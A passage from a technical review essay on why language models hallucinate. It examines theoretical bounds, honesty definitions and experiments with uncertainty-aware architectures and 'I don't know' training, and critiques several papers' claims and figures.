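The factor of two comes from comparing how often statements appear in the test with how often the model writes them. Each error in E has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of being the test item. If the model misjudges an error as valid, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. Valid statements that the model misjudges as errors fall below the threshold. They are twice as common in real text as in the test, because valid statements make up only half of the test. If δ is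 small, the model writes statements from below the threshold about as often as they appear in real text. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to valid statements, so the rest goes to errors.

In the birthday example, the model judges familiar people's birthdays perfectly and can only guess about unfamiliar people, who account for 20% of the test. It gets half of those wrong, so m is 0.10 and the main term of the bound is 0.20. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for arbitrary facts that includes prompts and "I don't know" replies. With s for the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, and N for the number of examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

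error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, the two correction terms total about 0.02, so the model's error rate on birthday questions is at least 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm with δ = 0 that errs on about 20% of these questions.

Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, scaling all of those probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. Training that can make this adjustment can therefore keep lowering the loss until δ is close to zero. A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, because δ compares two totals at a single threshold. A model with a δ of zero can still have a large expected calibration error.

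The architecture matters when a model misjudges statements that a better model would judge correctly. The preprint's example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time. A network that reads the whole sentence doesn't have this limit. Similarly, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the related model R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counted one. Improvements like these won't help a model give a birthday that is missing from its training data.

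### Why abstention escapes the bound

Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid reply, so a model that always gives that reply makes no errors. Suppose instead that the training text always gives a date, and a model answers the 80% of birthday questions it has memorized and abstains on the rest. All of this model's replies are above the threshold, but the same replies account for only 80% of the training text, so δ is 0.20. That cancels the 0.20 in the bound, and the model makes no errors. To be honest about unfamiliar birthdays, the model has to depart from the training text on those questions.

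Pretraining discourages a model from saying "I don't know". When the training text states a birthday the model hasn't seen before, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates incurs a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. If it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, the loss is about 10.5. The honest reply has a higher loss because pretraining rewards the model for predicting what the writer wrote, and the writer of an obituary, for example, knew the date. In training text, writers say "I don't know" when they don't know the answer, so a model that imitates such text perfectly will abstain where writers abstained, whether or not it has learned the answer.

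The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is therefore misleading if "calibrated" has its usual meaning. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is calibrated about an unfamiliar birthday, since each date has that chance of being right. The model produces a falsehood when it picks a wrong date and states it. With the same probabilities, a threshold rule could make it say "I don't know" instead. Scientist AI would also avoid the bound if it worked as planned, because it would report a probability of 1/365 for each date without asserting any of them.

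Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of answered questions and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It has little use as a language model, but it disproves the claim that every language model must hallucinate.

The preprint's result about grading is much narrower. It confirms that under ordinary accuracy scoring, some guess always has a higher expected score than leaving the answer blank, whatever the model believes about the answer. This no longer holds under the threshold rule, even if the model is unchanged.

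### One distribution and two kinds of uncertainty

A threshold on the model's probabilities works for birthdays because only one date is right. It fails when several answers are right. Compare two questions, treating each country's name as a single token:

- "Name one of the two countries that share the island of Hispaniola." The model gives Haiti and the Dominican Republic 50% each, and both answers are correct.
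- "Was the chemist Mara Velt born in Haiti or the Dominican Republic?" The model has no information about this invented chemist, so it also gives each country 50%. Suppose that she was born in one of the two. Half of its guesses would then be wrong.

The highest probability is 0.5 for both questions, and the entropy is ln 2 (about 0.69). A rule that uses only the next-token probabilities must therefore treat both questions alike. It withholds a good answer about Hispaniola if it abstains below 75%, and lets through a guess about Velt if it accepts 50%.

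The information disappears because the model's output is an average over all the ways the world might be:

p(token) = Σ_w P(w) × p(token | w)

Here w is a possible state of the world. In every state, writers name each of Hispaniola's two countries half the time. Velt was certainly born in Haiti in states with a total probability of one half, and certainly wasn't in the rest. Averaged over all states, the probability of "Haiti" is one half in both cases.

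To separate the cases, one needs to know how the probabilities would change with further information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write the uncertainty that some context C could remove as

reducible uncertainty = H(answer | question) − average of H(answer | question, C)

where H is entropy. If C is Velt's birth certificate, her birthplace becomes certain and the formula gives 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. Further reading about Hispaniola leaves both its countries as correct answers, so the result is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. The second entropy in the formula isn't a function of the original 50/50 split.

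This is a limit on the output layer. The network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer, can differ between the two questions. For example, one of these numbers could be high for familiar names and low for unfamiliar ones, while the two countries still had probabilities of 0.5 each. A probe could read that number, but it could not be recovered from the two probabilities. In a real network, the difference would probably also affect the tiny probabilities of other tokens, so the limit is strict only if the whole distributions are identical. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given network represents the difference at all. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were right.

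The argument also doesn't apply to everything a model can write. A user could ask, "Is there more than one correct answer?", and the reply would come from a new distribution. Developers could add an "I don't know" output and train the model to use it for Velt but not for Hispaniola. They could also train the model on pairs of answers, because two reliable sources would always agree about Velt's birthplace but often name different countries on Hispaniola. Each remedy supplies a second quantity, and none necessarily requires a new kind of hidden layer.

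### Mason and Anand's definition of honesty

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, ask whether anyone can tell an honest answer from a plausible invention by reading the text alone. Theorem 1 concerns a model whose replies depend only on the question. Let π(r | q) be the probability that it gives reply r to question q. They define the model as honest in a given state of the world, with a margin of ε, if it meets two conditions:

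- If the question has an answer in that world, the model gives a correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
- If it has none, or nobody knows the answer, the model abstains with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one world the study exists, and the definition of honesty requires the model to give its conclusion. In another there is no such researcher or study, and the model must abstain. The model gets the same question in both worlds, so its probabilities are the same. With a margin of 0.1, it would have to give the conclusion with a probability of at least 0.9 and abstain with a probability of at least 0.9. These probabilities would total at least 1.8, but they can't total more than 1. The same contradiction arises for any margin below 0.5.

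Mason and Anand's arithmetic is correct, but their definition of honesty requires the speaker to know the answer. Suppose a librarian has never heard of Dr. Yamamoto and says so. If the study exists, the definition would make the librarian dishonest, even though the reply fits the available evidence. A model that replied "There is a 30% chance that this study exists" would fail the definition whether or not the study exists, even if its estimates were well calibrated. Theorem 1 shows that nobody can reliably answer a question without the necessary information, but it doesn't rule out a model that abstains when it lacks grounds for an answer, or one whose confidence is calibrated.

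The theorem also keeps the model fixed while the world changes. If Dr. Yamamoto had published the study, the training data might have included it, and training would have produced a different model. The contradiction arises only between worlds in which training produces the same model.

Mason and Anand add that the theorem still holds for a system that looks things up, as long as it shows the user only text. This doesn't follow from the proof, because a search of the scientific literature would return different results in the two worlds, so the replies would no longer depend on the question alone. Mason and Anand later accept that a model which reads retrieved documents could behave differently in the two worlds.

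Mason and Anand's main practical proposal is to export the entropy of the model's token probabilities along with the text. This doesn't change the policy π that Theorem 1 is about. The network computes the entropy from the same question with the same weights, so the entropy would be the same whether or not the study existed. Their explanation of how to escape Theorem 1 relies on access to information about the outside world, such as retrieved documents, not on exported entropy. Entropy may still help a supervisor decide which answers to check, and they report measurements that support this use. But it measures how decisively a model writes, and they acknowledge that an honest "I don't know" and a confident correct answer can both have low entropy.

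### What a supervisor can teach without checking

Theorem 2 is about learning, and it does allow the model to read documents. A supervisor with a limited budget for checking rewards the model's answers. If checking an answer would exceed the budget, the supervisor sees only the question and the answer. Suppose that checking a claim about Dr. Yamamoto's study would exceed the budget, whether or not the study exists. The supervisor then sees the same thing in both cases and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that training adjusts the model identically in both, so no learning algorithm that relies on these rewards can teach it to give the answer in one case and abstain in the other.

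Identical rewards don't guarantee identical behavior. Mason and Anand used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify that the adjustments are identical if they depend only on what the supervisor observes. They argue only informally that the model's behavior must then be the same. But the model may read different documents in the two worlds. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the adjustment depends on what the model read as well as on the reward, and the same weights can give different replies to different documents. A supervisor could use easily checked questions to teach the model to answer when its documents support an answer and abstain otherwise. The theorem doesn't rule out that this habit would carry over to the Dr. Yamamoto case.

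The supervisor could also prefer abstention whenever an answer would take too much work to check. The model would then learn to abstain whether or not the study exists, which is honest in the ordinary sense but doesn't meet Mason and Anand's definition when the study exists.

Theorem 2 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's stated scope. The paper says that the limited supervisor represents checking after deployment, that people who prepare training data may spend unlimited time on each example, and that retraining a model to enforce honesty is out of scope. But the theorem is about a learning algorithm that optimizes rewards. If nobody retrains the deployed model, there is no learning for the theorem to limit. If developers do retrain it with carefully checked examples, the budget assumption no longer holds. The theorem fits best where a model keeps learning from feedback that nobody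 has time to verify, which is much narrower than the abstract's claim that the impossibility holds regardless of training procedure, including learning from human preferences.

A reward still can't convey a fact that the person giving it has no way to find out. This supports Bengio's objection that developers can't grade answers without a known ground truth. Mason and Anand also prove that adding judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passes on. Their result doesn't apply to judges who go back to the original answer or receive further information, such as retrieved sources.

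### Which limits apply where

The results fall into three groups, apart from the trigram bound, which applies only to one family of models:

| Scope | Result | How to avoid the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every architecture | A model whose writing matches its training text errs on arbitrary facts at about the rate of facts seen once | Abstain more often than the text does, or supply the fact in the prompt or a database |
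| Every architecture | A model that answers from the question alone can't meet Theorem 1's definition of honesty in both worlds | Give it information about the world, or define honesty by the grounds for a claim |
| An interface | One next-token distribution doesn't show whether its spread comes from ignorance or variety | Read the hidden states, ask a further question or compare pairs of answers |
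| An interface | A supervisor can't reward an answer for being true without a way to check it | Check more answers, or hope that training on checkable questions carries over |
| A scoring scheme | Abstention is never the best reply when it earns no more than an error | Penalize errors or give credit for abstaining |

The limits that hold for every architecture give no reason to prefer a redesigned one. A new network that still learned to match its training text would make up birthdays it didn't know at about the same rate as a transformer. The bound on facts seen once in training is a reason to change the pretraining objective, the data, the post-training or the checks on the finished model, but it doesn't show which of these would work best.

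## Experiments that redesign the network

The proofs leave open two ways a redesigned network could help. It could learn patterns that an ordinary network misses, or distinguish uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to variety in what could come next, which a single set of next-token probabilities doesn't do. Only experiments can show whether a particular design does either. Early experiments mostly used image classifiers. Several recent ones add a source of randomness to an already trained language model.

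### What image classifiers show

Network structure affects calibration, at least in image classifiers. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that making a network deeper or wider could reduce its errors while making it more overconfident. Networks with batch normalization, a layer that rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep training stable, were also less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues traced the effect of size to late in training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. This confidence carries over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes. How the networks were trained also mattered, since weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration.

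These results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks became more capable. But in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (layers that scan an image for small patterns). Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences, so they concluded that architecture was a major determinant of calibration. However, they compared existing families of models, which differed in more than architecture.

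Tao and colleagues (2023) compared networks more systematically in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, measuring the calibration of 117,702 convolutional designs from a catalogue. The designs differ in structure but share a training procedure, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of structure. Even so, a design's calibration on one collection of images poorly predicted its calibration on another.

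The image studies show that a network's structure can affect calibration, but they don't show which language model would be best calibrated. Their findings about convolutions or batch normalization don't carry over to transformers. An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so its highest softmax output is its confidence in the answer, whereas a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Image classifiers also usually train on each image many times, which leads to the overconfidence Guo and colleagues describe, while a language model may train on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. Finally, a classifier that must pick a label can't abstain.

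### Five designs for representing ignorance

Changing a network's depth affects calibration only as a side effect. Other designs are meant to represent uncertainty, and most of them also come from work on classifiers.

An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately, each from a different random starting point. Its users average the predictions and treat disagreement as a sign of ignorance:

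epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy. This has the same form as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' formula for reducible uncertainty, with the ensemble's members in place of further information. If two members are certain of different birthplaces for the invented chemist Mara Velt, their disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty. If both give each of Hispaniola's two countries 50%, none of their uncertainty does. An ensemble can therefore separate two cases that look identical in one network's output. It also multiplies the cost of training and running the model, and members that learn the same misconception from the same data will agree on it. The members of large models may also disagree less.

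A Bayesian neural network gets a similar effect from one network by giving each weight a range of possible values. It averages its predictions over the posterior, which is the probability of each setting of the weights θ given the training data D:

p(answer | question, D) = ∫ p(answer | question, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times, switching off random parts each time. Variational training learns an average and a spread for each weight. The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and assigns a wide spread to weights that can change without much effect on the loss. All three usually consider only weights near one solution. They also depend on a prior over billions of weights, and it is hard to say which prior would correspond to sensible beliefs about facts such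 as birthdays.

Distance-aware output layers lower the model's confidence when an input is far from the training examples. These layers measure distance between hidden states, so the designs usually also constrain the earlier layers to keep different inputs from getting nearly identical hidden states. But distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, which isn't the same as whether the model's answer is wrong. A question about Velt's birthplace has the same form as many questions about real people, so its hidden state could be close to theirs even though the model has no information about her.

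Evidential networks output an amount of evidence for each answer instead of a probability. Evidence of 50 for each of two answers gives the same 50/50 probabilities as evidence of 1 for each, but the larger total shows that the probabilities have more support. This needs only one pass through one network. But training examples contain answers and no correct totals, so the totals depend heavily on the loss that the designer chose. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that the epistemic uncertainty these networks learn should vanish with unlimited data but doesn't. They think the networks can still be useful for detecting unusual inputs, despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

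Epistemic neural networks add a random number, called an index, to the input. The network makes one set of predictions for each value of the index, and variation between these sets indicates ignorance. A small extra network can supply this variation, which takes much less computation than running a large ensemble. The extra network's random starting functions determine how much the predictions vary where there are no data. A designer has to choose these functions well without knowing what questions users will ask.

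### How Variational Routing works

All of these designs become computationally demanding if they cover every weight in a large language model. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) limit the randomness to a small but influential part of the model. They work with mixture-of-experts models, which replace one large block in a layer with many smaller blocks called experts. A component called the router chooses a few experts for each token, so the model can have many weights without using all of them at once. They point out that all 18 openly released models in the top 50 of the LMArena chatbot ranking had this structure.

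An ordinary router multiplies the token's hidden state u by a weight matrix W to get a score for each expert. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the router picks the experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by these probabilities. The same token in the same context always goes to the same experts, even if another expert scored almost as high.

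In the most successful version of Variational Routing, a small added network reads the hidden state and replaces the fixed scores with a distribution:

scores = uW + Δμ(u) + L(u)ε

Here Δμ is a learned correction to the original scores, ε is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and L determines how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. If two experts handle similar material, the model can learn to make their scores rise and fall together. When the model answers a question, it draws 35 sets of scores, applies the softmax to each, averages the probabilities and picks the experts with the highest averages.

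A small example shows how this can change the choice. Suppose a router has to pick two of four experts, and their fixed scores are 2, 1.1, 1 and −1. It picks the first and second. Now suppose the third expert's score is uncertain, with 0 in one sample and 2 in another, while the rest stay the same. The two softmaxes give these probabilities:

| Expert | Third score is 0 | Third score is 2 | Average |
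|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The third expert's average score is still 1, below the second's 1.1, but the router now picks it because its average probability is higher.

The method averages the 35 samples before choosing experts, so the experts run only once. A stricter calculation would choose experts separately for each sample, which could activate many more of them. Li and Wicker accept the bias from averaging first to save computation. The model also still produces one set of next-token probabilities, so anyone who wants to know how uncertain the router was has to read the spread of the scores separately, as they would with a probe.

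Training balances two aims. The added network should choose experts that lead to the right answer, but it also pays a penalty for moving away from a prior centered on the original scores:

penalty = ½ (tr Σ + ‖Δμ‖² − N − log |Σ|)

N is the number of experts and Σ = LLᵀ is the covariance of their scores. The penalty is zero when the correction is zero and the scores vary independently, each with a spread of 1. Training narrows the spread where noise would make the answer worse and otherwise lets it return toward 1.

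This differs from a posterior over weights, which narrows as evidence accumulates. The added network predicts a spread for every token, even in contexts unlike anything in its training data, and the formula doesn't require that spread to be wide where evidence is lacking. Li and Wicker argue that modeling the routing decision directly is better because noise in the weights affects it only indirectly. This is a reasonable argument about efficiency, but only the results can show whether the spread reflects a lack of evidence.

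### What Variational Routing improved

Li and Wicker tested three openly released, already pretrained models: Granite, with 3.3 billion weights, and versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, with 14.3 billion and 16.4 billion. They fine-tuned each model on multiple-choice questions in the ordinary way. They then froze everything, including the original router, and trained only the networks they had added to the ten layers where noise changed the choice of experts most.

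The table compares the ordinary router with the version that models correlations between experts. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions and MedMCQA contains medical ones.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, variational | ECE, ordinary | ECE, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Granite | 74.6% | 74.0% | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| OpenBookQA | Qwen | 80.4% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 0.014 |
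| OpenBookQA | DeepSeek | 80.2% | 80.0% | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| MedMCQA | Granite | 55.0% | 49.4% | 0.183 | 0.022 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen | 54.2% | 49.0% | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| MedMCQA | DeepSeek | 58.2% | 56.2% | 0.212 | 0.038 |

The headline claim that the method reduces ECE by up to 94% comes from the first row. The improvement is large for every model in the table. But two of the three models lost more than five percentage points of accuracy on the medical questions, although Li and Wicker say that the method doesn't degrade accuracy.

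The lowest ECE values are also hard to tell apart, because each test set has only 500 questions. If a perfectly calibrated model's answers fell into five groups of 100 with accuracies around 75%, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.03. An ECE of 0.015 is about as good as such a test can show. A simpler version, which ignores correlations between experts, gave Granite an ECE of 0.026, and that may be no worse than 0.015.

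Simpler kinds of randomness gave much of the benefit. On OpenBookQA, dropout in Granite's router lowered its ECE from 0.252 to 0.037. Sampling experts with a single fixed temperature lowered it to 0.107, though accuracy fell by three points. Li and Wicker call this baseline "Temp-Scale", but it applies the temperature to the router's probabilities rather than the model's output probabilities. They didn't compare their method with the usual temperature scaling of the output logits, which is the obvious alternative because it takes very little compute and never changes the model's top answer. The experiments therefore don't show whether Variational Routing would beat it.

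The second claim is a 12% increase in AUROC for out-of-distribution detection. Li and Wicker fine-tuned the models on OpenBookQA, then mixed its questions with questions from elsewhere. AUROC here measures how often the outside questions had greater uncertainty, not whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. For Granite, the average rose from 0.652 with the ordinary router's entropy to 0.749 with the spread of the new scores, a relative gain of 15% rather than the claimed 12%. The improvement came mostly from distant subjects. AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.844 for medicine and from 0.683 to 0.834 for law, but barely changed for a set of easy science questions (0.612 before, 0.609 after).

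The router's spread therefore responds to an unfamiliar subject. But abstention depends on telling right answers from wrong ones, and a model may answer an unfamiliar law question correctly and a familiar science question wrongly. Li and Wicker report neither a comparison of the spread on right and wrong answers nor any test of abstention. All their questions are multiple choice, and they instruct the model to reply with only a letter.

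The method also made routing more stable, by 38% according to the abstract. Under the strongest noise tested in Granite, the ordinary router kept fewer than five of its eight chosen experts and the new one kept between six and seven, judging by the average overlap. Li and Wicker add this noise to each of 1,536 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1% of the average length of a hidden state, so the noise as a whole is about 39% as long as the hidden state. They call it small because of the 1% figure, which makes ordinary routers seem more fragile than they are.

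The best-calibrated version adds 1.07% to the model's computation, slightly more than the claimed limit of 1%, and the two simpler versions stay below that limit. Sampling router weights instead would add 2.32%. One of the simpler versions learns a single temperature for each token, but its training can be unstable.

Variational Routing is built in under the strict sense because it adds random variables and layers to the network, but not under the wide sense, because Li and Wicker fit it after pretraining. The overconfidence it corrects may have come from ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The experiments show that a structural addition can repair calibration with little extra computation, but they don't test a model that has the variational router from the start.

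### Adding uncertainty to a finished model

If researchers can get similar improvements without training any new part, there is less reason to redesign the network. Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, apply a Laplace approximation to the experts themselves. They fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and then leave its weights alone. For the second of the two layers in each expert, they estimate how sharply the loss would rise if the weights moved. The weights then get a normal distribution around their trained values:

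weights ~ N(trained values, (F + λI)⁻¹)

F measures the sharpness of the loss, and λ comes from the prior. Where the loss is sharp, the data determine the weights closely, so the spread is small. Where it is flat, many settings would fit the data about as well, so the spread is large and the model's predictions become less confident. The full matrix F would be far too large to store, so Dialameh and colleagues compress it. The key calculation for each expert then needs only a 100 × 100 matrix.

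On one set of Winogrande questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, the reported ECE of a fine-tuned Qwen model falls from 0.312 to 0.031, compared with 0.247 for an ensemble. Accuracy hardly changes. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, ECE falls much less, from 0.140 to 0.115. Dialameh and colleagues say that their method has the lowest ECE on every benchmark for DeepSeek, but in their own MMLU results the untreated model has a lower ECE (0.101) than the Bayesian one (0.115). They also list temperature scaling as a baseline but leave it out of the main results.

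The figures need an independent check before they can count as strong evidence. On the smaller Winogrande set, all six methods are exactly 3.0 points more accurate with DeepSeek than with Qwen, and each method's standard deviation is the same with both models. On the medium set, the difference is exactly 1.0 point for every method, again with identical standard deviations. When models are fine-tuned on one subject and tested on others, every method's ECE on a given benchmark is almost the same multiple of its value in the original test. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce these patterns by chance.

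Taken at face value, the study's results also conflict with Li and Wicker's on which layers matter. Dialameh and colleagues found that leaving the first quarter of the layers out of the treatment hurt calibration most, with an ECE of 0.135 for Qwen, compared with 0.066 when they left out the last quarter. Li and Wicker found that changing the first ten layers of Granite barely helped (0.242), while changing the last ten helped more (0.104). The two methods alter different parts of different models, so both results could be right, but they don't support the idea that designers should always build uncertainty into the same part of a network.

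Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, intervene even later, while the model is answering. They work with classifiers based on BERT, an older kind of transformer that reads a whole text and assigns a label without writing anything. Their method leaves dropout on and runs the classifier several times. It measures how much each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) varies between runs. It then uses this variation to alter attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each token draws on the others. If a is the attention score between two tokens and U is the variation, the new score is

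a × exp(−λU)

where λ sets the strength of the effect. If the factor is 0.5, attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the attention weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The token now spreads its attention more evenly.

By default, U comes from the token that is doing the attending, so all of that token's scores shrink by the same factor. This doesn't single out unstable tokens among those being attended to, although Hossain and colleagues describe the method as giving unstable tokens less influence. Tokens could also look uncertain simply because their embeddings are large. Dropout either removes a number or slightly enlarges it, so the variation it causes is proportional to the number's size. Hossain and colleagues recognize this risk and include checks that rescale the embeddings.

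Average ECE over three tasks fell modestly, from 0.107 to 0.096. This is a reduction of about 10%, although the abstract gives an average relative reduction of about 20%. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on data like the training data, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using it together with their method.

Unlike the two mixture-of-experts studies, this one tests a form of abstention. The classifier withholds every answer whose confidence is below a threshold of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, and the researchers measure how many answers remain and how many of those are right. On four datasets that differ from the training data, temperature scaling reliably lowered ECE but wasn't always the best at choosing which answers to withhold. Hossain and colleagues found combining both methods the most reliable. These results agree with the earlier point that rescaling can fix ECE without improving the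 ranking of answers. But choosing whether to release one of a few labels is much easier than deciding whether to write a sentence about an unfamiliar person. The researchers leave models that generate text to future work.

### The same transformer with uncertainty learned early or added late

All these studies start with a network that someone else trained in the ordinary way, so they can't show whether uncertainty works better when a model learns it from the start. Qchohi and Rossi (2026) make a small, directly relevant comparison in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*. They train the same six-layer transformer from scratch in two ways, then add a Bayesian last layer to the ordinary version.

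The task is arithmetic modulo 29, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 28. Each problem has a hidden rule of the form

z = ax + by (mod 29)

The transformer is given examples of x, y and z but never a or b. If the examples are (1, 2, 13) and (4, 2, 22), subtracting the first from the second gives 3a = 9, so a is 3 and b must be 5. For x = 6 and y = 3, the answer is 33, which wraps around to 4. The transformer has to learn the rule from the examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. It is built like a small language model, with roughly 19 million weights, but its vocabulary is only the 29 numbers.

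The ordinary version uses AdamW, a standard training method that produces one value for each weight. The other version uses IVON, a variational optimizer that learns an average and a spread for each weight. At each step, IVON draws a random set of weights from the current distribution, measures the loss, and updates the averages and spreads. A weight's spread becomes small if changing the weight would sharply change the loss. IVON takes about as much computation per step as an ordinary optimizer. To add uncertainty after training, Qchohi and Rossi apply a Laplace approximation to only the last layer of the finished AdamW model.

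They varied the number of hidden rules in training from 32 to 512 and the share of x and y pairs from 30% to 80%. They trained four copies for each combination and tested them on new pairs with familiar rules, familiar pairs with new rules, and new pairs with new rules. With 256 or 512 rules in training, both versions were accurate on new rules when the pairs were familiar. On the hardest test, which combined new pairs with new rules, the ordinary model with the Laplace layer succeeded under a wider range of conditions than the IVON model, which was competitive only when training included the largest shares of pairs.

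So learning uncertainty during training gave no advantage in accuracy, and it did worse on the hardest test. But the optimizers used very different settings. AdamW had strong weight decay and IVON almost none, and weight decay can help models generalize on tasks of this kind. The two Bayesian methods also cover different parts of the network. IVON has a distribution over all the weights, and Laplace over only the last layer. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of when uncertainty is introduced.

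Both methods divide uncertainty with the entropy formula for ensembles, using 16 or 64 random draws of the weights in place of separate networks. When training included few rules, most of the uncertainty was epistemic. With 256 or 512 rules, the epistemic part fell sharply in both versions, and the models began to generalize in the same range. Qchohi and Rossi suggest that developers could use this drop to detect generalization without an answer key.

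They support the idea with a simpler model, a Bayesian linear regression that counts a prediction as correct if its squared error is at most ε. If L is the excess loss, meaning the loss above its final value, the probability of a correct prediction is approximately

p = erf(√(ε / 4L))

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 toward 1. Once the weights are fixed, each prediction is simply right or wrong, so all the uncertainty about its success is epistemic. It is greatest at p = 0.5, when L is about 1.10ε. Accuracy reaches 95% only when L has fallen to ε/8. The peak in uncertainty therefore comes before high accuracy, and Qchohi and Rossi observed the same order in the transformer. This could be useful to a developer who wants to know how training is going, but it doesn't give the finished model a way to decide which questions to leave unanswered.

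Another result raises doubts about how these methods separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Qchohi and Rossi gave the trained models between 1 and 32 examples of a hidden rule. As the examples increased, accuracy rose and aleatoric uncertainty fell, while epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell. But the task has no randomness, and two suitable examples determine the rule completely, so any uncertainty about the answer comes from missing information or from the model's failure to use it. Uncertainty that further examples remove is epistemic by definition, but the formula counts much of it as aleatoric.

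This happens because the formula compares different settings of the weights. If every setting gives the same probabilities to several possible answers, the formula measures no disagreement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues identified the same problem for ambiguous questions. A language model lacks information both when it missed a fact in pretraining and when its user left out a necessary detail, but even a perfect distribution over weights can flag at most the first case.

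When Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the z values in the examples with random numbers, accuracy fell and both kinds of uncertainty rose. Epistemic uncertainty rose less with IVON than with Laplace, which they interpret as a sign that IVON is more robust to corrupted examples. But IVON's accuracy fell too, so the smaller rise could equally mean that it gives less warning when the examples are unreliable. They recorded ECE, but the comparison they report covers only accuracy and the two kinds of uncertainty, so it doesn't show which version is better calibrated. It doesn't test abstention either.

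IVON can also train larger networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen and colleagues (2024) used it to train the language model GPT-2 from scratch. They report that IVON matched or beat Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, with nearly the same amount of computation, and that it gave better predictive uncertainty. Researchers could therefore run a larger version of Qchohi and Rossi's comparison. They would pretrain two language models with the same structure on the same text, one with IVON and the other with AdamW, and add a Laplace layer to the second afterwards. They would tune weight decay separately for each model and compare error rates when both answer the same share of questions.

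## Experiments that change the vocabulary or the pretraining objective

Developers can also keep a transformer's layers the same and change what it learns to predict, by adding an output that means "I don't know", altering the loss, or writing different training text. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found no examples of abstention in pretraining. Several experiments now come close, but they use either small models or models that had already been through ordinary pretraining.

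### A token for "I don't know"

IDK-tuning, introduced in *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024), is an early attempt. It adds one new token, IDK, to a model's vocabulary and continues pretraining on ordinary text with a modified loss. The loss uses the model's own mistakes, so nobody has to label which facts the model knows.

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position puts all the probability on the token that came next in the text. IDK-tuning keeps that target whenever the model's top choice is correct. When the top choice is wrong, it moves a share λ of the target to IDK:

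λ = Π × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

Here p(correct) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, p(top) is the highest probability it gave to any token, and Π is a cap, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.5. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the top token has 0.5. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the new target is 0.6 on the correct token and 0.4 on IDK. If the correct token had a probability of 0.4 instead, the target would be 0.9 on the correct token and 0.1 on IDK.

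When the model's top choice is correct, the loss adds a penalty for any probability on IDK:

penalty = −log(1 − p(IDK))

The penalty is about 0.01 when IDK has a probability of 0.01, and 0.69 when it has a probability of 0.5. Without the cap and the penalty, the models learned to put most of their probability on IDK everywhere.

The cap keeps at least half of the target on the correct token, but IDK can still become the most probable token when the model can't tell which token is correct. In the example of the unfamiliar person's birthday, with each date as one token, the ordinary loss was 5.9 for an even spread over the dates and 10.5 for putting 99% on "I don't know". The new loss reduces the 10.5 to about 5.3, because half of the target is now on IDK. Putting half the probability on IDK and spreading the rest over the dates reduces it further, to about 3.6. The loss for the even spread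 is still 5.9, so the honest reply now has the lower loss.

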